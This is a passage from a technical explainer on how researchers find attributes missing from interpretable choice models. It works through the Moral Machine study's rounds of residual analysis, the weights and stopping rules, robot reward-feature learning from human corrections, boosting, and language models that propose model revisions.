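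Differences between people show up only through their effect on the pooled shares. In the example with the divided group, a good network would reveal the error by predicting 94% for the third item, but it would make the same prediction if everyone shared one unusual preference. To tell a divided group from one with a shared preference, researchers need repeated answers from the same people, or facts about them.

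Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, draws the practical conclusion. If a model predicts much worse than the best possible use of its inputs, the researcher should look for new structure in those inputs. If it is already close to that limit, better predictions require new measurements. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, turn the comparison into a number:

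$$\text{completeness} = \frac{E_{\text{naive}} - E_{\text{model}}}{E_{\text{naive}} - E_{\text{best}}}$$

The three $E$ terms are the average prediction errors of a naive rule such as guessing, the model, and the best possible rule with the same inputs. The researchers estimate the last error from a lookup table with many answers per entry. They found that a leading theory of how people value gambles was 95% complete, while the best model they tried of how people imitate random sequences was only 24% complete. Combining the same inputs in new ways could improve the second model a lot, but the first only a little.

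Hybrid was 84% complete relative to the lookup table and 96% complete relative to the network, with a coin toss as the naive rule and the share of wrong predictions as the error. But completeness is an average over all the choices, and Hybrid was still off by about 40 percentage points on some dilemmas.

### Turning a group into a variable

To find the missing attribute, a researcher groups similar items from the top of the list. It helps to restate every error in the same direction first. For example, errors of +40 and −40 points on saving the left side can be the same mistake if the human stands on the left in one dilemma and on the right in the other.

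The researcher next reads the current weights to work out how they produce the wrong prediction for the group. This often narrows the search by showing which terms are too strong or what the formula cannot express. The researcher then encodes the suspected attribute as a variable, refits all the weights, and checks the new predictions on items outside the group.

The flats model has only one weight, +0.41 for cheapness, so nothing in its formula can lower a flat's value for noise. The new variable equals 1 for a flat on a busy road and 0 otherwise. With $w$ as the weight on cheapness and $b$ as the weight on a busy road, the best fit satisfies

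$$w = \ln\frac{0.80}{0.20} = 1.39 \qquad\text{and}\qquad w + b = \ln\frac{0.40}{0.60} = -0.41$$

This gives $b = -1.79$ before rounding. The predictions are now 80% and 40%, both residuals are zero, and the log-likelihood of the 200 choices rises from −134.6 to −117.3.

The weight on cheapness more than tripled from 0.41, although nobody's answers changed. The old weight had combined a liking for low rent with a dislike of noise, because one of the two cheap flats was noisy. A weight in an incomplete model is therefore a poor measure of how much people care about that attribute, even when the attribute clearly matters.

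The zero residuals are weak evidence for the new variable, because two weights can match any two shares between 0 and 1 if the items differ on that variable. If the cheaper flat in item 2 were also the only one on the ground floor, "ground floor" would have fitted just as well. The revised model can be tested on new items. It predicts that 80% will take the cheaper flat when both flats are on busy roads, because the noise cancels out, and that 96% will take it when only the more expensive flat is on one. If only 60% took it in the first case, the new variable would be wrong or incomplete.

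A failure to improve is also hard to interpret, because when several attributes are missing, adding a correct one may not noticeably help until the others are added too. The simulations in *A Neural-embedded Choice Model* included a formula that lacked three combinations of attributes. Adding the one with the largest effect did not noticeably improve the predictions, even though the simulated people did use that combination to choose.

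### Humans against animals

Agrawal and colleagues grouped the errors by hand. The paper before their main study lists the characters in five dilemmas where the network did much better than the choice model. In each, the car is heading for a human crossing illegally, and it can swerve and kill an animal crossing legally. The table restates their figures as the share of people who save the human.

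| Human | Animal | Observed | Choice model | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnant woman | Cat | 0.779 | 0.411 | 0.797 |
| Infant in a stroller | Cat | 0.826 | 0.425 | 0.801 |
| Male doctor | Dog | 0.688 | 0.307 | 0.707 |
| Man | Cat | 0.692 | 0.308 | 0.734 |
| Old woman | Cat | 0.670 | 0.306 | 0.622 |

Most people saved the human, but the model predicted that most would save the animal. It subtracted value from the human's side twice, once because the car had to swerve to save the human and once because the human was crossing illegally. Together, these penalties outweighed the difference in value between a human and an animal. For the man and the cat, the model predicted that 30.8% of people would save the man, which means the penalties outweighed that difference by 0.81.

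Adjusting the existing weights could not have solved this. At the best fit, the errors cancel for each attribute in the formula, so if the penalty for crossing illegally was too large in these dilemmas, it must have been too small in others, and the fitted value was a compromise between them.

The researchers concluded that people also follow a principle of saving humans over animals, whatever the crossing signal and the position of the car. They added it as a binary variable. The rule subtracts one side's value from the other's, so a 1 on both sides would cancel out, and the variable therefore has to belong to one side. It can equal 1 for a side with only humans when the other side has only animals, and 0 otherwise. Agrawal and colleagues describe contrasts like this as at least as complex as twenty-way combinations of the inputs, so a search through pairs and triples would not find them.

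The five rows support the idea of a single missing constant. The published figures imply that, in every row, the model would need to give the human between 1.5 and 1.9 extra units of value to raise its predictions to the observed shares. If the errors came from the value of one character, such as the pregnant woman, this amount would vary more between rows.

But in all these dilemmas between a human and an animal, the human is also crossing illegally and in the car's path, so the group alone can't show which of these facts matters. Agrawal and colleagues report that when a car was heading for a man and the alternative was to hit a dog, 79% of people saved the man if there was no signal and 66% if he was crossing illegally. People therefore favour the man even without a signal, but less when he crosses illegally. This supports adding a preference for humans to the model while keeping its penalty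 for crossing illegally.

The dilemma with 649 answers provides a further check. After the first revision, the predicted share letting the car kill the four humans rose from 11.5% to 16.4%, which is close to the network's prediction and well within the range for similar dilemmas. Hybrid had counted the advantage of a human over an animal four times, once for each pair, whereas the new variable counts it once, however many characters there are. The revision therefore raised the humans' predicted chances of being spared where the model had them too low and slightly reduced them where it had them too high.

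A careful reader of the raw residuals could probably have found this attribute too, after checking the suspicious record. The second-largest raw residual, with two women against a dog and a cat, belongs to the same group as the dilemmas in the table, and the authors note that the two lists overlapped in this round. The largest raw residual did point strongly the other way, which is why the authors say the attribute would have been hard to justify from the raw list.

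### Age and the other contrasts

Further down the list, the researchers found a second group, in which the two sides differed mainly in age. These five examples also come from the forerunner, with the results restated as the share saving the younger person.

| Younger person | Older person | Car heading for | Observed | Choice model | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boy, crossing illegally | Old man, crossing legally | Boy | 0.650 | 0.353 | 0.659 |
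| Girl, crossing illegally | Old woman, crossing legally | Girl | 0.663 | 0.358 | 0.679 |
| Girl, crossing illegally | Old woman, crossing legally | Old woman | 0.732 | 0.430 | 0.731 |
| Boy, no signal | Man, no signal | Man | 0.887 | 0.583 | 0.903 |
| Woman, no signal | Old woman, no signal | Woman | 0.744 | 0.525 | 0.731 |

Illegal crossing cannot fully explain the errors, because the last two rows have no signal and the model still undervalues the younger person. The researchers added a variable that favours the young when the two sides differ mainly in age. A single constant fits less well here than it did for humans and animals, because the extra value needed ranges from about 1.0 for the woman to 1.7 for the boy facing a man. The researchers later split the contrast into finer age groups.

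The corresponding list in the main study also shows why a group of large errors needs to be checked against the data. In its last two rows, the network predicted shares of 0.403 and 0.395, but the observed shares were 0.523 and 0.476. Each dilemma had more than 5,600 answers, so these gaps of 12 and 8 points are far too large to be sampling noise. The smoothed residuals put the choice model's error at 23 points for both dilemmas, while its actual errors were in the same direction but were 11 and 15 points.

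The residuals suggested two of the first six attributes: humans against animals and old against young. Both are contrasts built into the Moral Machine. Agrawal and colleagues then added the other four built-in contrasts, which they knew from the experiment's design: sex, fitness, status and number of characters. They report the improvement for all six together, so their figures do not show how much the first two contributed. A researcher studying ordinary purchases would have no such list from which to add the missing attributes.

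Even so, reading the errors worked better than a blind search. In the blind search, the researchers started with Hybrid's attributes and their two-way and three-way combinations, then repeatedly removed those whose weights could plausibly be zero. The resulting model had 181 features and an accuracy of 75.8% on held-out dilemmas, compared with 76.0% for Hybrid with the six contrasts.

They also gave the six contrasts to the neural network as extra inputs. Its predictions improved with small samples but hardly changed with large ones, which suggests that, given enough data, the network had already learned the contrasts from the character counts. One would expect this result if the data already included every attribute needed and the formula was only missing combinations of them.

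Agrawal and colleagues give two reasons for having a person name the attribute, a step that other researchers have since tried to automate. First, a person can connect the attribute to earlier research, as the paper does with Amos Tversky's work on similarity. Second, a person can reject a pattern that predicts well for the wrong reason. The paper cites models of medical images that had learned to rely on information specific to a hospital. Rejecting such patterns depends on the person's judgement, because a wrong attribute that fits a familiar theory will also look meaningful.

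### Missing features in robot learning

Robotics researchers use a different signal, a person's physical correction of the robot, to detect missing attributes, which they call features. Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup of coffee over a laptop, and its owner pushes the arm aside. The robot plans its path using a reward, which corresponds to an option's value and is a weighted sum of the path's features. If the features include height above the table but not distance from the laptop, changing the weights cannot properly account for the push.

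Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, detect this with an extended form of the logistic rule:

$$P(\tau) \propto e^{\beta R(\tau)}$$

Here $\tau$ is the path that results from the person's input, $R$ is its reward, and $\beta$ measures how closely the input follows the reward. At $\beta = 0$ the person seems to act at random, and at very large $\beta$ they pursue the reward almost perfectly. Earlier methods typically fixed $\beta$ in advance, but this one estimates it along with the weights. If $\beta$ is low for every setting of the weights, the known features do not explain the input.

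*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) uses a low $\beta$ as the cue to ask for help. The person places the arm where the missing feature is strongest, directly above the laptop, and guides it away until the distance feels comfortable. The method assumes that the feature weakens along the way, so every earlier position should score higher than every later one. In the experiments, the average movement had 39 recorded positions, which yields 741 comparisons. A small neural network learns the feature from these comparisons. The method adds the feature to the reward with a weight of zero, then uses the original push to set the weight.

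In three tasks with one unknown feature each, this method recovered the true reward more accurately than one that learned from whole demonstrations, even though the demonstrations contained more data. Twelve people new to the method also taught features in a simulator, and their features were much closer to an expert's than to random ones. All twelve had technical backgrounds. The researchers told them which feature to teach, so the study doesn't show that people can identify the missing feature themselves.

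This signal can arise from one person's single correction, whereas a residual requires many answers to the same item. But a low $\beta$ shows only that something is missing, and the person has to supply it. Noise can also make a raw residual look like evidence of a missing attribute, while the 2020 paper on $\beta$ warns of the opposite error, in which a robot mistakes a missing feature for slight noise in the person's input. This risk grows with the number of features, because a larger set can explain almost any single push.

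Later work, *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), considers a different ambiguity, in which the robot already has a feature but the person's demonstrations leave its importance unclear. If the distance from the laptop varies widely across demonstrations, the person may not care about it or may have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright. The robot can't tell which from the demonstrations alone, so it names the feature and asks for more demonstrations that take it into account. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) directs the person's attention to such features when asking which of several behaviours they prefer.

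A push also changes many things at once, including the arm's posture and its distance from every object on the table. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, therefore keep the robot's movement fixed and let the person move the objects. When a cup stood next to the laptop, none of their models could learn from arm movements that only the laptop mattered, but one could learn this when the laptop moved. They also tested a preference for avoiding the laptop only when the robot carries an open cup. The 2021 method learned the same feature for open and closed cups because its inputs did not include whether the cup was open.

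Other researchers use language models to correct the robot's features. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, have a language model compare the robot's path with the person's and name the feature that explains the difference. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) starts from a person's spoken or written correction and allows for features that are irrelevant or too narrow as well as missing. For example, after a complaint about coffee near a laptop, it can add a feature for the laptop, broaden that feature to all electronics, and drop a feature about a bowl. On a scale where 1 is the best possible behaviour, Peng and colleagues' method, which only adds features, scored 1.00 when the only fault was a missing feature. When an existing feature was too narrow, it scored 0.59 and the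 flexible method scored 0.91. The flexible method relies on the language model's common sense, which works for widely shared preferences but fails for personal or counterintuitive ones.

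## How the errors change from one round to the next

Adding an attribute and refitting the model produces a new list of largest errors, which is the starting point for the next round. Agrawal and colleagues completed four rounds. They published scores for every version of their model and the largest errors for all but the last.

### Four rounds and their scores

In round 1, the researchers added the six contrasts built into the Moral Machine. In round 2, they used the new errors to find contrasts that the site's designers had not built in, such as pregnant women or doctors against other humans. They also split some of the original six. For example, they replaced old against young with old people against adults, adults against children, and old people against children. In round 3, they let the effect of each contrast vary with the car's lane and, separately, with the crossing signal. In round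 4, they let it vary with particular combinations of lane and signal.

Contrasts alone were not enough because people's judgements depended on the situation. When the car was heading for a boy crossing illegally and the alternative was to hit an old man, 64% of answers saved the boy. With a man added to each side, only 52% saved the boy's side. The two added men cancel in Hybrid, so its prediction cannot change. A contrast for such mixed groups could lower the prediction, but it would also lower it when the boy was crossing legally, where 88% of answers saved his side with or without the extra men.

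Choices between a man and a woman also show why round 4 was needed. When the car was heading for the man and there was no signal, 19% of answers saved him, far below the average of the shares for legal and illegal crossing, which was 39%. When the car was heading for the woman, the corresponding shares saving the man were 49% and 50%. A formula in which lane and signal act separately would have to lower the man's chance of being saved by a similar amount in both lanes, which does not match these figures.

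The researchers scored each model on held-out dilemmas in three ways. Accuracy is the share of answers that match the side the model rates as more likely. The area under the curve, or AUC, measures how well a model ranks dilemmas. If one answer is drawn at random from those that saved the left side and another from those that saved the right, the AUC is the probability that the model gave the left side a higher chance in the first case than in the second, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for a model that ranks no better than chance and 1 for a perfect ranking. The flats model with cheapness alone predicts 60% for both items, so its AUC is 0.5. Once it also includes noise, it predicts 80% and 40%, and its AUC on the same 200 choices is 0.71. Predictions of 51% and 49% would also score 0.71, because the AUC depends only on the order of the predictions.

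The last score is the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which is twice the number of weights minus twice the log-likelihood, so lower is better. The researchers report a normalised version, which appears to be the AIC divided by the number of answers. With millions of answers, the penalty for even 211 weights is well under 0.001 per answer. As they point out, the AIC then measures little more than the probability the model gave to people's choices.

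| Model | Weights | Accuracy | AUC | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 22 | 0.756 | 0.814 | 1.052 |
| After round 1 | 28 | 0.760 | 0.823 | 1.021 |
| After round 2 | 43 | 0.764 | 0.825 | 1.019 |
| After round 3 | 127 | 0.764 | 0.829 | 1.003 |
| After round 4 | 211 | 0.768 | 0.830 | 0.999 |
| Neural network | over 3,000 | 0.768 | 0.833 | 0.999 |

The number of weights after rounds 2 and 3 is inferred from the final list, assuming the researchers added no new contrasts after round 2.

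The final model matches the network on accuracy and AIC but has a slightly lower AUC. The improvement is small in absolute terms, with the typical probability the model gave to the answer a person chose rising from about 59% to 61%. More than half of the gain in AUC and AIC came in round 1, which added only six weights.

Which later round helped more also depends on the score. Round 2 raised accuracy by 0.4 points but barely changed the AIC, while round 3 improved the AIC but barely changed accuracy. Accuracy changes only when a prediction crosses 50%, so round 3 must mostly have corrected the predicted sizes of majorities when the model already had the right side. The researchers wanted a model to get these sizes right.

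In the study that preceded the main one, the same six contrasts closed more of the gap, raising accuracy from 76.3% to 77.1%, compared with 77.4% for the network. The starting model in that study recorded only whether each type of character was present, so the contrast between more and fewer characters probably gave it information about how many characters there were, which Hybrid already had.

### What stayed on the lists

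The published error lists are labeled "second iteration", "third iteration" and "fourth iteration". These labels could refer to the model at the start of a round or at the end, but one entry suggests the start. The "second iteration" list includes a dilemma with 3,879 answers that matches a choice between a criminal and a dog. The researchers describe that kind of error as a result of round 1 that they then corrected. If so, the lists cover the following models.

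| Model | Largest raw residual | Second-largest raw residual | Largest smoothed residual | Fifth-largest smoothed residual | Total answers to the top five smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 0.879 | 0.540 | 0.427 | 0.417 | 7,942 |
| After round 1 | 0.830 | 0.600 | 0.332 | 0.277 | 11,755 |
| After round 2 | 0.839 | 0.605 | 0.268 | 0.249 | 11,537 |
| After round 3 | 0.847 | 0.517 | 0.277 | 0.245 | 1,191 |

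(All residuals are shown without their signs. On the list after round 2, one prediction appears as 0.693, which would put its dilemma out of order. The table assumes a misprint for 0.393.)

The largest raw residual hardly changes, because the suspect dilemma with 649 answers tops every list. The rest of the raw list soon settles too, with the same five dilemmas filling it after rounds 1 and 2 and four of them remaining after round 3. In all four, the network's predictions are also at least 39 points from the data, although each dilemma has more than 350 answers. A researcher relying on raw residuals would have spent rounds 2 to 4 looking at the same few dilemmas, several of which may be faulty records.

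The smoothed list changes much more. None of Hybrid's five largest smoothed residuals is still on the list after round 1, and the largest residual falls from 43 points to 33 and then 27. This is the best evidence in the study for using a reference model. The first lists gave weaker evidence because both kinds of residual pointed to the same problem, humans against animals.

After round 3, however, the largest smoothed residual was slightly higher than before. The dilemmas that appear on more than one list show that some predictions had become worse. The figures are the shares of people who choose to kill the group on the left.

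| Answers | Observed | Network | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 649 | 0.994 | 0.168 | 0.164 | 0.155 | 0.147 |
| 1,124 | 0.000 | 0.442 | 0.600 | 0.605 | 0.517 |
| 1,113 | 0.288 | 0.680 | 0.791 | 0.806 | 0.763 |
| 365 | 0.326 | 0.719 | 0.709 | 0.709 | 0.766 |
| 175 | 0.269 | 0.283 | not listed | 0.541 | 0.560 |
| 359 | 0.315 | 0.290 | not listed | 0.539 | 0.552 |

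In the last two rows, the data and the network agree, and the model moved further from both in round 3. This can happen because refitting maximizes the likelihood of all the answers together. The dilemma with 175 answers contains only about 1 in 87,000 of the dataset's answers, so a slightly better fit elsewhere easily outweighs a worse fit there.

Those late errors are real, since a gap of 29 points between the model and the data is nearly eight standard errors with 175 answers. But the five dilemmas on the final smoothed list each have fewer than 400 answers, and predicting all five perfectly would lower the AIC by only about 0.00002. By this stage, ranking errors by size alone is a poor way to find changes that would improve predictions. The list could still help researchers find an unusual moral judgement, or a larger class of similar dilemmas that each have too few answers to appear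 on it.

### How favouring humans created an error about criminals

Round 1 added a fixed bonus for a side with only humans when the other side had only animals. The bonus suited most of the eighteen types of human but not criminals. In cases with no signal where the car was heading for a dog and could swerve into a criminal instead, 52% of the 3,879 answers saved the criminal. The revised model predicted 78.6% and the network 50.9%. Agrawal and colleagues had already noticed this problem in the forerunner, where people sometimes favoured the animal and otherwise preferred the criminal only by a small margin.

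To match the data on this dilemma, the model had to lower the criminal's value by about 1.2. A change that large to the criminal weight would have made the predictions inaccurate for dilemmas between criminals and other humans, which use the same weight. The researchers instead added a separate contrast for dilemmas between criminals and animals, and later tested the effect in an experiment.

In the final model, both contrasts apply to a criminal facing a dog. The general one has a weight of +1.034 and the exception a weight of −0.727, and each has eight further weights that adjust it for the lane and the signal. Only the general contrast applies to a man, so his case is simpler to calculate. Suppose the car is heading for a man, a dog is on the other side, and there is no signal. The man's weight exceeds the dog's by 0.006. The contrast adds 1.034, its adjustment for a car heading for humans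 adds 0.828, and the general penalty for swerving subtracts 0.427. The logistic rule converts the total, 1.441, into a predicted share of 81%, compared with an observed share of 79%.

Repeating this for both characters in every combination of lane and signal gives the predictions below. The bonus column is the total that the general contrast and its adjustments add to the human's side.

| Car heading for | Human crossing | Bonus for humans | Man saved, predicted | Man saved, observed | Criminal saved, predicted | Criminal saved, observed |
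|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | legally | 0.91 | 83% | 81% | 53% | 50% |
| Human | no signal | 1.86 | 81% | 79% | 46% | 44% |
| Human | illegally | 2.36 | 70% | 66% | 43% | 37% |
| Dog | legally | 0.24 | 86% | 85% | 59% | 56% |
| Dog | no signal | 1.24 | 84% | 83% | 55% | 52% |
| Dog | illegally | 1.68 | 73% | 69% | 44% | 43% |

The exception reduced the error in the dilemma that exposed the problem from 27 points to about 3. The predictions are all slightly too high. Errors cancel across each attribute in the formula, so the predictions must be too low in some other dilemmas between humans and animals, perhaps those with larger groups.

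Agrawal and colleagues conclude that participants did not treat criminals as human for this purpose, and that the model needed to remove the "human" label from them. The final weights support a weaker claim, because the criminal keeps some of the bonus that comes with the label. Without a signal, the exception cancels 62% of the bonus when the car is heading for the criminal and 83% when it is heading for the dog. These percentages depend on how the model divides a criminal's disadvantage between the exception and the criminal's own weight. The data show more directly that people split roughly evenly between a criminal and a dog.

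### Reading the final weights

The researchers describe their final model as "entirely interpretable" and list all 211 weights, 22 from Hybrid and nine for each of 21 contrasts. A person can trace any prediction through the sum, as with the man and the dog, but can't in practice do the same with the network. Inferring a moral principle from a single weight is much harder than tracing a prediction.

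The weight for humans against animals, 1.034, is a starting point that the formula adjusts, so it doesn't equal the bonus for humans in any of the six situations in the table. The weight for legally crossing humans, −0.653, reduces the general advantage of crossing legally, 1.115, because the signal matters less when the other side has only animals. The negative weight doesn't mean that people hold lawful crossing against humans.

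Many of the weights are also redundant. In any dilemma between humans and animals, the car is heading either for the humans or for the animals. If each variable $x$ is the difference between the left side and the right, it follows that

$$x_{\text{humans}} = x_{\text{car on humans}} - x_{\text{car on animals}}$$

The minus sign is there because the last variable belongs to the animals' side. Lowering the first and third weights and raising the second, all by the same amount, therefore leaves every prediction unchanged. The published weights are 1.034, 0.828 and −0.207. Weights of 0, 1.862 and −1.241 would predict the same choices but would appear to show no general preference for humans.

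A pattern in the published weights shows how the software selected one of these possibilities. In all 21 contrasts, the first weight equals the second minus the third, apart from rounding. In one contrast, for example, 0.828 + 0.207 = 1.035, and the published first weight is 1.034. A ridge penalty produces this pattern. It adds a term to the fitting that grows with the sum of the squared weights, so that among settings with the same predictions, the one with the smallest sum is selected. The researchers fitted their models with scikit-learn, a software library that applies such a penalty to logistic models by default. A search that starts with every weight at zero can leave the same pattern. In either case, the division between the three weights came from the software rather than from people's choices.

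Each contrast contains two more such relations, because when one side is crossing legally, the other is crossing illegally. For example, the weight for legally crossing humans equals the weight for a car heading for legally crossing humans (−0.303) minus the weight for a car heading for illegally crossing animals (0.350). So 63 of the 211 weights are exact differences of others, and the data can determine at most 148 separate quantities. Each contrast has six of these quantities, one for each combination of lane and signal. A table of those six totals, like the bonus column above, would be shorter than the published list and would not depend on the penalty.

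Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) describe a general form of this problem in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*. Suppose a model subtracts 1 from the value of a flat that is both noisy and on the ground floor. An equivalent model subtracts 1 for noise and 1 for the ground floor, then adds 1 back if the flat has at least one of the two faults. The predictions are identical, but only the second model gives each fault an effect of its own. The researchers propose choosing the version in which each combined effect contains only what the separate effects cannot explain. A short algorithm moves the rest into the simpler terms without changing any prediction. The result depends on how common each combination is, so for the Moral Machine it would partly reflect the mix of dilemmas on the site.

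The final weights for individual characters need similar care. A man has a weight of 0.339 and a dog 0.333. The dog's weight is higher than those of six types of human, including an old man (0.271) and a homeless person (0.208). Four in five people still saved the man over the dog, but the contrast accounts for nearly all of that preference, so the individual weights hardly show it. The contrast doesn't apply to mixed groups, so the model predicts that swapping a man for a dog in one would barely change a side's value. This is a strong prediction about dilemmas that the main categories of the game rarely produce, and it needs to be checked against data from those dilemmas.

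The contrasts also overlap, and the list of weights doesn't define which dilemmas each one covers. When a boy is crossing illegally in the car's path and an old man is on the other side, the weights for the two characters, the lane, the signal and "old vs. young" predict that 22% will save the boy, but the observed share is 64%. An error that large would have topped every smoothed list after round 1, so other age contrasts must also apply to this dilemma. One of them, "old & adult vs. adult & young", has a weight of +0.808 when the car is heading for the younger side, while the matching weight for "old vs. young" is −0.277, so neither weight alone shows how people treat the young.

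People can therefore inspect the model, but they can't treat each weight as a separate finding. The model after round 1 comes closer to the claim. It has 28 weights, which a person could plausibly keep in mind, and it captures more than half of the total gain in AUC.

### Letting an algorithm choose the terms

As an alternative to reading errors, Agrawal and colleagues tried a blind search, a form of Bayesian feature selection. They began with 1,562 features, most of them combinations of Hybrid's attributes. Each feature's weight had a prior (a distribution of plausible values set before seeing the data) centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.1. After each fit, they dropped every feature whose 95% credible interval (the range of plausible values for its weight given the data) included zero.

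| Step | Features | Accuracy | AUC | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,562 | 0.757 | 0.816 | 1.058 |
| 3 | 678 | 0.758 | 0.818 | 1.046 |
| 7 | 250 | 0.759 | 0.819 | 1.041 |
| 14 | 181 | 0.758 | 0.819 | 1.040 |

The procedure discarded nearly nine-tenths of the features without hurting performance, but the resulting model was worse on every score than the 28-weight model after round 1. The final hand-built model has about as many weights as this one, so its advantage comes from the contrasts, which were not among the candidate features here, and not from its size.

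The 181 features are no easier to interpret. The feature for a boy together with a female doctor has a positive weight (0.084), while the one for a girl together with a female doctor has a negative weight (−0.057). With this much data, a weight can differ reliably from zero without being important or having an obvious meaning.

Gradient boosting is a closer relative of the residual method, because it builds a model by fitting errors in stages. It starts with a very simple prediction, calculates the residuals, fits a small model to them, adds a fraction of that small model to the prediction, and repeats. *Boosting for high-dimensional linear models* describes the version for ordinary numerical data as repeated least squares fitting of residuals. For choices, the quantity that boosting fits is exactly the raw residual. If $y$ is 1 when a person takes option A and 0 otherwise, and $v$ is the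 difference in value between the options, the log-likelihood of the answer is $yv - \ln(1+e^v)$. Its slope is

$$\frac{d}{dv}\left[yv - \ln(1+e^v)\right] = y - p$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability of A. Averaged over the people who answered an item, $y - p$ is the observed share minus the predicted one.

*State-of-the-art in selection of variables and functional forms in multivariable analysis* (2019) describes a common version of boosting that tests each variable separately, picks the one that best fits the current errors, and adds perhaps a tenth or a hundredth of its estimated weight. The earlier estimates don't change during that step. Agrawal and colleagues instead had a person invent the new attribute, then re-estimated all the weights and used the full estimates.

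The flats example shows why it matters to refit all the weights when steps are large. With the weight on cheapness frozen at 0.41, the best weight for a busy road is −0.81, which corrects item 2 but leaves item 1 at 60% when the true figure is 80%. Refitting both weights together corrects both items. Boosting corrects both by adjusting the cheapness weight again in later steps, which is one reason it takes many small steps.

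Boosting can also use small decision trees, which combine several variables through yes-or-no splits. Trees could approximate some of the contrasts without anyone naming them, but each contrast would then be spread over many trees. *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* (2024) breaks such a collection of trees into separate effects and combinations that people can plot. This breakdown has the same ambiguity as the final Moral Machine model, because a separate effect can be absorbed into a combination without changing any prediction. The paper applies a similar correction.

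### When to stop

Agrawal and colleagues recommend continuing until the predictions of the choice model and the network converge, but in their case study they stopped when the two models' scores were as close as possible. They also say that when to stop is up to the modeller.

Two models can have equal scores but make different predictions. Suppose that 60% of people take the cheaper flat in each of two items. A model that predicts 70% and 50% gets the same log-likelihood as one that predicts 50% and 70%, although they differ by 20 points on both items. After round 3, the choice model and the network already had similar scores (an AIC of 1.003 against 0.999), but their predictions still differed by up to 28 points on individual dilemmas. The average squared smoothed residual, weighted by the number of answers, would measure convergence directly. The researchers report neither this average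 nor an error list for the final model, so it is unclear how closely its predictions matched the network's.

A stopping rule tied to a reference model also depends on which reference model the researcher trains. Goel, Das and Chopra (2026), in *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, trained a small transformer, a neural network that compares all the characters in a dilemma with one another. It predicted 77.1% of held-out Moral Machine choices correctly, and a slightly larger version reached 77.5%. They used a different part of the data, so these scores do not prove that the earlier network, which scored 76.8%, could have been improved. But a more accurate reference network would have delayed the stopping point and possibly led to more attributes.

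Another option is to stop when a round brings little improvement on held-out data. In the Moral Machine case, this could easily have ended the work too early. The AIC fell by 0.031, 0.002, 0.016 and 0.004 in the four rounds, so a researcher using this rule would have stopped after round 2 and missed the larger gain in round 3. A researcher who used accuracy instead would have stopped after round 3, which brought no gain, and missed the improvement in round 4.

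Boosting avoids this problem by running past the likely stopping point and choosing the best step afterwards. In an example from *The Evolution of Boosting Algorithms* (2014), the software draws 25 random samples from the data with replacement, fits the whole sequence to each, measures the prediction error at every step on the observations left out, and picks the step with the lowest error. This is easy for an algorithm but takes much more work when people have to read errors and invent attributes in each round. They could still run one or two extra rounds and discard them if they didn't help.

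Statisticians have disagreed about whether boosting needs to stop early, and the answer depends on how performance is measured. *Comment* (2008), a reply to a review by Peter Bühlmann and Torsten Hothorn, argues that more steps rarely increase the fraction of cases that AdaBoost, an early boosting method, misclassifies, and that stopping early can do harm. Bühlmann and Hothorn answer in *Rejoinder* (2008) that the harm in the published examples is only about 1 or 2%, while failing to stop can do serious harm in other tasks, including estimating probabilities. Their warning applies to a choice model because it has to predict shares. Its accuracy could stay the same while its predicted shares become too extreme, so a stopping rule should use the log-likelihood or a similar measure.

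Another reason to stop is that each added weight improves the model much less by round 4. The AIC fell by about 0.005 for each weight added in round 1, but by only 0.00005 for each weight added in round 4. With millions of answers, the AIC's penalty for extra weights is far too small to outweigh even these small gains. A researcher who wants a model that people can understand has to require a larger improvement from each new term, and the data don't determine how large it should be.

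The AIC's penalty for extra parameters matters in small datasets. Binz and colleagues had only 96 answers for each fit, so an extra parameter had to raise a participant's log-likelihood by more than 1 to improve the AIC. They fixed the number of rounds at five in advance and ran the process thirty times, ten from each of three starting models. The resulting models had an average AIC of 80.72, still worse than the reference model's 72.5, with a standard deviation of 17.05. Some runs might have benefited from more rounds, but the best model had already slightly outperformed the reference. Once that happens, gaps between the two models are as likely to come from the reference's mistakes as from the choice model's, so they no longer show what to add next.

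## Language models that propose the missing attribute

In the Moral Machine study, people read the lists of errors and worked out which contrasts the formula lacked. Binz and colleagues call this the "method of staring". Since 2025, several groups have tried using language models for it instead. Each round still involves choosing which errors to show, proposing a change, refitting the weights, and deciding whether to keep the result. The language model proposes the change, often by rewriting the choice model as a short computer program, so it can add an attribute, combine existing ones or change the form of the formula. Ordinary software refits the weights, as it did before. People still set the rules for choosing errors and accepting proposals, and the systems differ mostly in those rules.

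### Automated scientific minimization of regret

Binz and colleagues named their method *automated scientific minimization of regret*, where "regret" means the gap between the choice model and the reference model. They tested it on answers from the older study with 96 choices between fictitious products. Each of the four experts had approved or rejected each product, and participants knew how reliable each expert was. If an expert with a validity of 90% approves only one of the two products, that product is better nine times in ten.

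The researchers started from three strategies that psychologists often use to describe such choices. Each gives an expert's approval a fixed weight:

| Strategy | Expert 1 (90%) | Expert 2 (80%) | Expert 3 (70%) | Expert 4 (60%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weighting | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weighted adding | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Take-the-best | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

Suppose that expert 1 approves only product A and the other three approve only product B. Equal weighting favours B by 3 to 1, and weighted adding favours it by 2.1 to 0.9. Take-the-best favours A by 1 to 0.875, because under its weights the most reliable expert who distinguishes the products outweighs all the less reliable experts combined. The program multiplies the difference in value between the products by a number fitted to each participant, which measures how consistently that person follows the strategy. It then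 applies the logistic rule.

Each round has four steps:

1. Software fits the current program to each participant's answers by maximum likelihood.
2. It picks out the answers that Centaur predicted better than the program, by at least 0.05 in log-likelihood.
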